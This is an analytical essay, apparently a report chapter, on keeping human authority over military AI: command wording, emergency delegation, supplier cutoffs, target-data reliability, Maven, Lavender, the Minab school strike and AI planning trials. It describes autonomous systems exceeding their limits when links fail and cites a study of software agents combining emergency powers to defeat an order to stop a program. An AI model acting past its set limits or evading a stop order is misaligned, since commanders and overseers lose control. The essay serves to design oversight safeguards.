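A complete table does not show whether the people in it are involved enough. The US standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The best argument for this wording is that the right amount of involvement varies. An officer with an hour to consider a strike on a launcher should examine that target individually, but an officer with eight drones 120 seconds away may do better to judge the situation once and turn on raid mode. A rule requiring the same involvement in both cases would be either too weak for the first or unworkable in the second.

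Human Rights Watch objects that the Pentagon has never made clear what counts as an appropriate level of human judgment, or who decides. It prefers "meaningful human control", because control covers both the mental judgment and the physical act that prevents harm. The distinction is a good one, because a commander can judge a target correctly and still be unable to stop the weapon when a bus drives up.

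The Pentagon removed the word "control" from parts of its directive in 2023. According to Human Rights Watch, an official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgment. The directive still uses the word "appropriate", which is also unclear.

In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement at the UN talks, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion. Parties that endorse such control can still disagree about whether a given weapon should exist. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and on autonomous weapons that target people. The UK Ministry of Defence also uses the phrase, and says that it achieves such control through "context-appropriate human involvement". It accepts that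 some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that developers can modify a system until it complies.

For whoever writes the specification, the choice of phrase matters less than the contents of the table. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), existing definitions of meaningful human control tend to share four elements: operators with enough training and information, a way to intervene in time, a well-tested and predictable system, and accountability throughout the system's life. A reviewer can check each of these. A force that prefers the American wording could adopt the same four checks and lose little flexibility, because the time needed to intervene can differ from one weapon to another.

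### Commanding a machine

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They argue that control depends on a steady link between the operator and the machine, which an enemy will try to jam, and that close supervision slows down autonomous systems, which forces buy for their speed.

Their alternative borrows from mission command, an approach that goes back to the Prussian army and is now NATO's command philosophy. The commander explains a mission's purpose, desired result and limits, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Under the proposal, some subordinates would be machines, which could also divide a mission and delegate the parts to other machines.

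The paper illustrates this with a fictional unarmed robotic vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the one partly hidden by trees. The commander tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and to notify the commander with a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5% to the journey time.

Dust on the track slows the vehicle, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this and takes the detour, even though the message doesn't get through. The commander receives the news partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

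Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should, and in this case the vehicle probably did make the right choice. On a 40-minute journey, the difference between 5% and 7% is only 48 seconds, and the soldier could have died if the vehicle had stopped to wait for a signal.

However, the order in the story was also flawed. The commander asked for a notification and a recommendation, which could mean "tell me and carry on" or "tell me and wait". The paper treats the 5% as a limit on the vehicle's authority, but the commander never said what to do if the message failed. It's also unclear whether the earlier slowdown counts towards the total delay, which would then be nearly four minutes. The vehicle had to settle these questions itself, and the commander's later approval couldn't authorise a detour that had already begun. If the detour had crossed a minefield that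 only the commander knew about, the same decision would look reckless.

This reasoning is more dangerous when the machine is armed. Suppose a commander sends a missile to search a square five kilometres on each side for rocket launchers, and a launcher drives out of the square just as the link fails. Because its mission is to destroy launchers, a missile using the vehicle's reasoning might widen each side of the square by 7%. This would add about 3.6 square kilometres that nobody has checked for civilians. Giving the vehicle more freedom when it lost contact made sense because waiting was the main danger, but a weapon that loses contact should normally have less freedom.

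A specifier can keep the useful part of the proposal by marking each limit as either a reporting point or a boundary. The vehicle may pass a reporting point if its message fails, but must stop at a boundary. Journey time would usually be a reporting point. The search area, the permitted types of target and the time limit for an attack should be boundaries, however strong the case for crossing them.

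### Whether a machine can grasp intent

The proposal depends on the machine understanding the commander's purpose well enough to act on it in situations the order didn't cover. A review that Hepworth and colleagues cite rates machines as suited to accepting risk, because they can quantify it, and unsuited to mutual trust. It rates them "yes and no" on commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues accept that trust can't be mutual, and suggest that a commander can instead have confidence in a machine that behaves predictably.

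A commander's intent is a short statement of purpose, method and result. Current language models handle such statements well, which gives some reason for optimism. They can repeat an order in their own words, point out a contradiction and ask what to do if the road is blocked. In the story, the vehicle reads the order back before it leaves, as a human subordinate would.

Having a machine read back an order shows that it has the words right, but gives much less evidence of what it will do when the order's wording conflicts with its purpose. People can also easily misread a machine's behavior. In the paper's example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because its algorithm gives too much weight to familiar data, but the soldiers might think it has bonded with the sergeant.

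Staff could test whether a machine can follow the purpose of an order while staying within its limits, without first deciding whether machines "really" understand anything. They could write 300 cases in which following the order literally would defeat its purpose, or in which pursuing the purpose could lead the machine past a limit, and compare the machine's choices with those of experienced officers. Even if the machine made no unacceptable choice in all 300, its true error rate on such cases could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. That might be good enough for evacuating casualties, but it is a weak basis for letting a machine reinterpret limits on an attack, especially since an enemy will look for cases that the staff didn't write.

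Assigning authority also raises the question of who answers for a mistake. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads up to a machine's deployment, and they would hold the whole military unit accountable. But each member of the unit could then blame another. The White House defines the chain of command as a succession of *individuals*, and JSP 936 calls for named people. Either policy allows a machine to carry out a delegated task, but the table still has to list a person for that task.

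### Emergency authority

People under attack will want to skip steps in any authority table, so it's better to write the shortcuts in advance and limit them. Raid mode is one such shortcut. It replaces a separate approval for each target with one approval that lasts up to ten minutes.

In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) propose rules for this kind of delegation. They worked out by hand how software agents in an invented defence computing system could undo a lawful order to stop a program. No single emergency power was enough to defeat the order, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations were. The system is fictional and they ran no experiment, so the proportion can't be applied to real forces. Their rules are still sensible, and most apply to the air base.

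Someone other than the holder should renew an emergency power. At the base, the duty officer opens raid mode and only the base commander can extend it. Otherwise a tired officer could keep renewing it all night. Raid mode might lapse during an attack if the commander is out of contact, so the commander's deputy should also be able to extend it and should sit in a different shelter.

The software shouldn't be able to declare the emergency that gives it more freedom. If raid mode began automatically at six nominations, a flock of birds could trigger it. An enemy could also fake six drones on the radar to make the interceptors fire at whatever flew past next. The table therefore requires the sergeant to confirm the raid.

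Delegated authority should cover a specific kind of act, and the person or system that receives it shouldn't be able to pass it on. That rule conflicts with letting a machine delegate parts of its mission to other machines. The conflict is manageable if the commander approves the whole arrangement beforehand, including which machines may receive which tasks, but it is much harder to manage if the first machine chooses which machines to delegate to during the mission.

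Reviewers should also look at all the emergency powers together. For example, one rule might let the recognition software mark a track as "high confidence", a second might let the sergeant skip the camera check for high-confidence tracks, and a third might let the duty officer approve validated targets as a group. Each rule saves a few seconds and looks harmless, but together they let the software's own score move a target through almost every step before an attack.

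Finally, an order to stop has to block restarts too, because many computer systems automatically restart a program that has shut down. Otherwise, a maintenance program could override the duty officer by bringing the AI back 30 seconds after the officer disables it. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that blocking restarts can also delay legitimate ones.

### The supplier's power over the system

The base-defence table has no row for the company that supplies the AI, yet the company may be able to switch it off without asking anyone. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes five ways in which suppliers can influence military decisions. A supplier can build refusals into a model or its terms of service, change the model's behaviour through an update, or withdraw access. It can also hide the model's workings, so the unit can't find out why the model refused a request.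 Fifth, staff gradually get used to what one product will and won't do, and start to plan accordingly.

The White House's June 2026 memorandum, which also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements and interprets the termination order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

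The memorandum concerns what a supplier is able to do, beyond what it promises. A supplier that runs a model on its own computers can stop the model whatever the contract says. To remove that ability, the force would have to run its own copy on computers it controls and decide for itself when to install updates.

This creates a different risk, because the supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault but can no longer disable the software. Suppose the maker of the recognition software learns that the latest version mistakes air ambulances for attack drones. It needs a quick way to reach someone who can switch the software off. A specifier could add a row to the table that lets the supplier report a fault to a named officer, who must decide within an hour whether to do so.

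### The Anthropic dispute

The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. In July 2025 the two had announced an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for national security, according to Wei and Shu. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. Its contracts barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

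In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept that language by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in Pentagon systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

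Anthropic challenged the decision in court. A federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, according to The Cove. But on September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a parallel designation. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude presented a national-security risk.

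On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth didn't give the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court hadn't decided by November 20, and the September ruling stands while the request is pending. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

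One strength of the Pentagon's position is that commanders, unlike companies, answer to an elected government for what they do. It is hard to see why a supplier's policy should prevent a commander from carrying out a lawful order, particularly in the middle of a war.

However, "any lawful use" is a broad term. US policy allows autonomous weapons that pass review, so a company that accepts the term may find its model in a weapon for which it thinks the model is too unreliable. The Pentagon can also read a contractual limit before signing and buy another product for the prohibited tasks, whereas it can't plan around a supplier that might use a hidden off switch during an operation. A specifier should treat the risk of a cutoff as urgent whatever the courts decide about contractual limits.

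### Models that a force can replace

Wei and Shu conclude that a force should be able to change suppliers without changing who decides. They list four properties that a system needs in order to preserve human authority:

- *contestability*, which means that authorised staff can reject or override the AI's output without bringing the work to a halt;
- *traceability*, so that they can see which model, version, data and rules shaped the output;
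- *an escalation structure*, which automatically sends ambiguous or high-stakes cases to more senior people;
- *non-self-execution*, which means that a model's output can't directly trigger an attack or another act of comparable weight.

The officer in the earlier example had little contestability, because approving a target took one click but refusing one required a written explanation. The fourth property suits software that plans or nominates targets. Taken literally, it would rule out raid mode, in which the software's output triggers an attack. A force that wants raid mode has to make an exception and rely on the time limit and the officer's stop command instead of individual approvals.

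The paper proposes that all models deliver their results in a common format to a state-owned software layer, so that any model can be replaced. This layer would hold the rules, logs and approval steps, so that none of them would exist only in a supplier's instructions or hidden filters. The paper also suggests that purchasers check whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

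The argument is conceptual, and replacing a model is harder than the common format might suggest. Suppose a replacement for the launcher recogniser catches as many launchers but wrongly flags 3% of other vehicles instead of 1%. Analysts would have to check about 300 false alarms a day instead of 100. The new model would plug in easily but overwhelm the analysts. A force that wants a real alternative has to test the second model in advance and let its staff practise with it.

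State ownership of the rules also does not guarantee that they are good. It removes the supplier's influence, including any restraint the supplier would have imposed. If only the supplier's contract kept a model out of an unsuitable weapon, the armed force needs its own rule to replace that contract.

### Coalition partners with different rules

In a coalition, the person who authorises an attack may rely on another country's AI. The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a target recommendation from a partner's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. A partner's analysts, whom the commander has never met, spent 16 hours building the intelligence behind it. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for the legal officer's advice. The commander asks whether they are operating to the partner's standard or Australia's.

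The legal answer is fairly clear, because the commander remains bound by Australian law and Australian rules of engagement. The practical difficulty is that the partner built its own standard into the tool, and 90 seconds is too short to examine it. The Cove therefore suggests procedures for units to draft and practise beforehand. A warning flag could mark a recommendation if a partner supplied it or someone recently updated the model. The flag would change the records the unit has to keep, but it wouldn't stop the strike. Above a set threshold, a second person would have to agree. The legal officer would work through a short script, which includes checking whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.

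These checks take time. If the legal officer takes 30 seconds and the second person takes 20, the commander has 40 seconds left. The Cove recommends that units state the maximum delay a second person may add, so that they know before deployment whether the procedure fits into the time available. If it doesn't, the table should specify that the commander refuses or asks for more time.

The UK Ministry of Defence is stricter about using partners' AI than about sharing its own. Before British forces use a partner's AI, the senior officer responsible for AI in the British organisation concerned must be satisfied that it meets UK policy. When Britain shares its own AI, that officer should be satisfied "as far as possible" that the partner will use it in line with that policy. The weaker requirement is realistic because Britain can't supervise another country's operations centre, but it means that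 a British model could operate under an authority table that British officers would not have approved.

Wei and Shu suggest that allies need compatible ways to record where data came from, what limits apply and who gave approval, but don't need identical models. Compatible records would let the Australian commander quickly see what the partner had checked, but wouldn't show which country's limits apply when they differ. A coalition's authority table therefore needs an extra column showing which country's rules bind the person in each row. If a British duty officer takes over from an American at midnight, the conditions for opening raid mode may change too, and the crew should know that before the first drone appears.

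## Keeping target information reliable from sensor to decision

An officer with clear authority to approve an attack can still destroy a farm truck if the information on the screen is wrong. Kill-chain integrity requires authentic, current and traceable information at every step. Those terms are too general to test a system against, so whoever writes the specification has to turn them into data that stays attached to each target from the sensor onwards.

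For the unit that hunts rocket launchers with a drone, the record of one flagged truck might look like this:

| Field | Example | What the officer can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Drone 4, main camera, image 20718 | Whether two reports rest on the same image |
| Time observed | 14:02:10 | How far the truck could have moved since |
| Model version | Recogniser 3.2, installed on Tuesday | Whether anyone has tested this version over this terrain |
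| Confidence | 0.94, calibrated on summer test images | How far to trust the score here |
| Independent sources | One | Whether a different kind of sensor agrees |
| Caveats | Trees hide the rear half of the truck | What the analyst was unsure about |

The unit also has to store what the officer saw at the time of approval, including which details were visible only after another click. If it keeps only the database entry and someone corrects that entry an hour later by adding a warning, an investigator will think the officer ignored it. Storage is no obstacle, since 5,000 nominations a day would take up 25 gigabytes at five megabytes per screen image.

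The Cove suggests a spoken procedure for the targeting board, in which the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one before authorising the strike. This makes a missing item hard to overlook, but it only helps if both people know how far to trust a score of 0.94.

### How much one flag proves

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through a district and 50 of them are launchers. The recognition software catches 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. It flags about 47 launchers and 199 other vehicles, so only 19% of its flags are right. Launchers are so rare that even a small error rate on the other 9,950 vehicles produces far more false flags than true ones.

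If a radar of equal quality then checks the flagged vehicles, and its errors are independent of the camera's, it confirms about 45 of the launchers and 4 of the other vehicles. About 92% of the vehicles that both sensors flag are therefore launchers, but the unit now misses about five launchers instead of two or three.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result. Before any flag, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 199. A flag is 47.5 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle (95% divided by 2%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by that much. The first brings them to about 0.24 to 1, or 19%, and the second to about 11 to 1, or 92%. A second report drawn from the same image leaves the odds unchanged, because it repeats any mistake the software made in reading that image.

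Real sensors usually fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. Suppose 40 of the 199 false flags are lorries loaded with steel pipes, which look like launchers to both the camera and the radar. Both sensors now flag about 45 launchers and 43 other vehicles, and the share of these that are launchers drops from 92% to 51%. Testing each sensor on its own wouldn't reveal this, so the project team has to test both on the same vehicles and count how often they are wrong together.

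The base rate also affects what the confidence score means. If the developers calibrated the software on a set of images in which half the vehicles were launchers, a score of 0.94 meant a 94% chance that a vehicle in that set was a launcher. In this district, where one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, the same score means a chance of about 7%. The average flag is more likely to be right, because many flags score above 0.94. It would be more useful to show the officer how many of the last hundred similar flags were right than to show the score.

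### Mistaken, outdated and faked targets

Misidentification shows up as a fall in the share of flags that analysts confirm, or as a cluster of false alarms around one kind of vehicle. If the share drops from 19% to 10% in a week, perhaps the harvest has started and the roads are full of farm machinery that the software was not trained to recognize. The main safeguard is a second sensor that fails for different reasons.

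Missed launchers are harder to notice. Only two or three of the roughly 9,750 vehicles the software didn't flag are launchers, so an analyst who checks 100 of those vehicles at random will almost certainly find none. The unit can learn more by driving known vehicles past the camera and counting how many the software catches.

Information can also be correct when someone records it and wrong by the time someone uses it. A truck may have moved, or people may have started using a building for something else. If a database lists 5,000 military buildings, its records are three years old on average, and 2% of such buildings change use each year, about 300 entries are now wrong. Better image recognition won't fix them, because the software may match a building perfectly to an outdated entry.

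An expiry time for each kind of information would help. A truck's position might expire after a minute and a building's use after six months, and the software would then block the target's nomination until someone had checked the information again. The expiry period has to start when a sensor or a person observed the target. If it starts when a clerk copied the record into a new database, a ten-year-old observation can appear current. A common sign of this error is a record with a recent edit date but no recent image to support it. Even a recent image may not show how a building is used, since a school and a barracks can have similar roofs, so the analyst may need a different kind of evidence about who uses it.

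An enemy can also create false information on purpose. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams adapting a civilian robot or vehicle for military use to test how much its performance drops outside the conditions it was designed for, and to pay particular attention to what an adversary might do. For the launcher recogniser, that means testing it on inflatable launchers as well as real ones.

Decoys and forged messages need different defences. A digital signature proves that a message came from a particular drone and that nobody altered it on the way, which stops an enemy from inserting a fake track. It doesn't protect against decoys, because the drone will correctly sign a picture of an inflatable launcher. A heat sensor might expose the decoy, since it has no engine. Other signs of decoys are a sudden jump in the number of flagged targets, or several "launchers" that look exactly alike and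 leave no tyre marks.

Spoofing, or sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real, can also corrupt a target's reported position. If fake satellite signals shift the drone's estimate of its own location by 400 metres, the targets it reports may be off by the same distance. The drone can check for this by comparing the satellite position with its motion sensors and with landmarks in the video. On the operator's screen, the roads in the video will no longer line up with the map.

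### One source counted twice, and caveats that disappear

Suppose the recogniser flags a truck in image 20718 as a launcher. An analyst copies the flag into a daily summary, and a partner's headquarters enters the summary in its own database, which feeds back into the first unit's system. The fusion software now holds three reports that all come from one detection. If it treats them as independent, it will calculate a 99.8% probability that the truck is a launcher, although the correct figure is still 19%.

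To prevent this, every report should carry the number of the original image, and the software should count images instead of reports. Partners may object, because the origin of a report can reveal a secret sensor. They could instead attach a code that identifies the observation without showing who made it. Until they do, the safest assumption is that a partner's report repeats something the unit already has. The usual sign of a repeat is agreement that is too exact, such as coordinates that match to the last digit or the same spelling mistake in two reports.

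Caveats tend to disappear when information moves between systems with different formats. An analyst writes "possible launcher, partly hidden, needs a second look". The next system has a field for the type of target but none for doubts, so it stores "launcher". The map at headquarters then shows the same red symbol it uses for confirmed launchers. Every system has worked as designed, but nothing on the map shows the officer that the identification was uncertain.

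The specification can make the caveat a required field and have the receiving system reject any record whose caveat it can't store. This rule is likely to meet some resistance, because a strict system will sometimes reject an urgent and correct report over its format. A reasonable compromise is to let the report through with a visible "unconfirmed" mark that only a named analyst can remove. Reviewers can also look for records in which confidence rises from one system to the next without any new observation.

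### What the UK asks of AI advice

Under JSP 936, teams whose AI advises an operator should identify the operator's other sources of information and where they come from. An officer who has no other source, such as a radar picture or a patrol's report, may base a decision on the AI's advice alone.

The rule is a "should", which JSP 936 uses for good practice that teams apply as far as possible. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements, such as the requirement that a document or image made with the help of AI state that fact. A British officer can therefore count on knowing that AI produced a target list, but not on having anything to compare it with.

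A team could also follow the rule without gaining much, because the rule covers identifying other sources but not having the operator consult them. It also doesn't explicitly say that the sources should be independent, although an attentive reviewer would see from the provenance if the "alternative" was a second program reading the same video. For target nominations, a specifier could make the rule compulsory and require at least one alternative to use a different sensor and different software. This would slow down some attacks. Where there is no time for a second source, as in defence against incoming missiles, the specifier should record the exception and the reason for it.

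### Maven

The Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform from the software company Palantir, is the main US system for handling target information. It brings data together on a digital map. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon planned to make it a "program of record", which would give it stable funding.

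Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson (GZERO Media, 2026). Adding large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, raised the number of targets it could process from around 1,000 a day to 5,000. Manson reports that, according to the military, commanders still make the final decisions, but she says the process leading to those decisions now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check.

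The number of feeds is a poor measure of the number of independent sources, since many feeds can carry reports of the same image. The rate at which targets arrive matters more. Suppose 200 analysts each spend eight hours a day checking targets. At 1,000 targets a day, each target gets 96 minutes of an analyst's time. At 5,000, each gets about 19 minutes, and the military would need 1,000 analysts to bring that back up to 96.

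US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, describes the opposite effect. In a Bloomberg interview that Jewish World Review reprinted, its spokesperson, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI screens data first so that analysts can concentrate on "higher-level analysis and verification". This is plausible, because nobody can watch every hour of drone video. But the information becomes more reliable only if the force uses the time it saves for better checks rather than more targets.

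Outsiders can't easily tell which has happened. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, says military AI has been subject to "minimal transparency", which shields it from public scrutiny and oversight by lawmakers. An outsider repeating the launcher calculation for Maven would need to know its error rates in the field, the share of real targets among the objects it examines, and how often its feeds are wrong at the same time.

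### Lavender

The best-known earlier case is Lavender, a system that Israel used in its war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military relied on AI-derived target lists on a large scale, and that officers approved targets faster than traditional verification would allow. Officers reportedly took about 20 seconds to approve a recommendation. Abraham's report drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, according to The Cove.

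The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It denied that the system acted autonomously, said its systems aid human analysis rather than replace it, and described the published figures as "baseless in fact".

The Cove argues that an army needs a written procedure whether the list held 37,000 names or 3,700, and whether the error rate was 10% or 1%. That is right about the procedure, but the numbers matter a great deal to the people on the list. The higher figures would mean that 3,700 people were on it by mistake, compared with 37 at the lower figures.

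The Israeli description doesn't show whether the information was reliable, either. A database that cross-references sources can, like any other program, count the same source twice. An outside reviewer would want to know how many independent observations supported each name, how old they were, and what the officer saw before approving. If the Israeli military is right about how its analysts worked, a record of these details would be its best evidence.

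### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, has been a much larger test. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within about a week. By April 9 the total had passed 13,000, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long anyone studied each target, since planners probably chose many of them well in advance.

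Official statements have mostly dealt with who decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said AI had sped up processes that used to take hours or days but that humans still made the final decision to strike, according to defence-industry.eu. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", ABC 17 News reported. Both statements could be true even if the people deciding relied on bad information.

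They did so at least once, on the first day of the war, when two US Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. Press reports put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed.

Four months after the strike on the Iranian school, the administration was still silent about it, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). On July 13 lawmakers demanded the findings of the investigation (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said leaders had held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence.

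The Pentagon has not released its review of the strike on an Iranian school, so what is known about the causes comes from the press. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline overstates these findings, which list AI as one cause among several. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti gave a similar list in *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (Ведомости, 2026), but it was relaying the same Bloomberg investigation and is not independent evidence.

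A warning about the data may also have been lost. *Обо всем знали* (2026), ИноСМИ's Russian translation of an article it credits to The Wall Street Journal, reports that an analyst said before the strike that the data were inaccurate, and that nobody took the remark into account.

If these reports are right, the school was on the target list because of old information and a lost warning, and a more accurate recogniser would probably not have saved it. An expiry date on the entry might have, if someone had had time to act on it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up. This fits the reported findings, because software that correctly ranks an outdated entry will send the officer an outdated target sooner.

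Bad target data is a much older problem than AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* reports that a 2016 Pentagon manual warned that careless target development could have "negative strategic repercussions". AI increases the number of targets a headquarters can produce before anyone notices a fault in the data. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The number of targets the software nominates is also a poor measure of its performance, because false alarms increase the count.

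### The revised targeting doctrine

During the war, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine. The new version, approved in April 2026, allows greater use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and described in *Le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

*五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a report by the Chinese service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), says that humans initiate actions under the current rules, but that the doctrine envisages a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control. It adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of rivals might even require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the changes followed years of study and drew on lessons learned. Sputnik was summarising Western press coverage of internal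 documents, so its exact wording deserves some caution.

The US Air Force released its own updated targeting doctrine on May 1, according to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). The update adopts 50 revised definitions from the joint doctrine, though perhaps not from the April version, and adds requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm. The newsletter's short summary doesn't mention AI. Meeting the new requirements will take staff, and staffing cuts were among the reported causes of the Minab strike.

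At present, an analyst who starts work on a target can notice that the image is old or that two reports come from the same drone. If AI starts the process instead, the first person to look may see a finished proposal that already specifies a weapon and a time. Automatic checks on the information's age, origin and caveats would then have to run before a proposal is created, and any record that failed one would go to an analyst instead.

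## Limiting what AI planning tools and agents may do in command and control

A course-of-action tool is software that turns data about the situation and a commander's intent into a ranked list of plans. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, the principal attack planner for the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Whether a planning tool supports or controls the kill chain depends largely on its permissions, which determine what it may read, what it may change, and which other systems will act on its messages.

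### From intent to a ranked list

Suppose the unit that hunts rocket launchers has confirmed one near a village. The tool starts with the launcher's position, the aircraft and missiles available, their fuel, the weather and the location of the school. It also needs the commander's intent, which might be to destroy launchers before they fire on the town while keeping every strike at least 300 metres from the school. A language model can translate that intent into limits for a planning program, but an officer should check the translation.

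The US Air Force splits the next part of the work into three functions (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). One tool recommends possible actions against the target, such as destroying it or jamming its radio. Another ranks the aircraft, missiles or jammers that could carry out each action. A third adds the support that the leading choices need, such as a tanker or an escort.

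In the launcher case, an armed drone might be able to attack in 6 minutes with a 70% chance of success, and a jet in 14 minutes with a 90% chance. If the tool starts with the percentage chance of success and subtracts one point for each minute of delay, the jet scores 76 and the drone 64. If it subtracts three points per minute, the drone scores 52 and the jet 48. The right penalty depends on how soon the launcher might fire and how much harm it could do, so the commander should set it. If the commander doesn't, a developer's default will determine which plan the officer sees first.

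### The Air Force's planning trials

The Air Force has tested such tools in Las Vegas in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). After the first experiment, in 2025, the service claimed that AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

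For DASH 2, seven teams had two weeks to build software that picks the best weapon for a target. The final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the software. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people.

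Major General Robert Claude was more cautious. He told reporters that human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. But not all of the AI's plans were viable, he said. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

Checking for errors like these can take up much of the time that AI saves. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, ten plans take 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff took to write three. Checking only the top three would take six minutes and still save time, but all three could share the same fault. In one case in DASH 2, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one flaw had apparently made about a fifth of the recommendations invalid.

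DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the most impressive figures. Tools from seven teams and personnel from the US, Canada and Britain planned responses to the same kinds of problem, such as an airstrike or a disabled Navy vessel adrift at sea. The tools took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid". Only 48% of the people's plans were valid.

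Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and gave them one hour. The participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The company with the 97% score had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software, so it did some of the work before the timed exercise began. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

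The comparison is also between the best tool and typical human performance. If seven equally good tools were each right 80% of the time and wrote 30 plans each, the luckiest would usually score about 90%. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but a force that buys the winning tool should expect a somewhat lower score next time. The 97% also measures only the machine's plans, not the final decisions of a crew that uses them. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and found them a good starting point.

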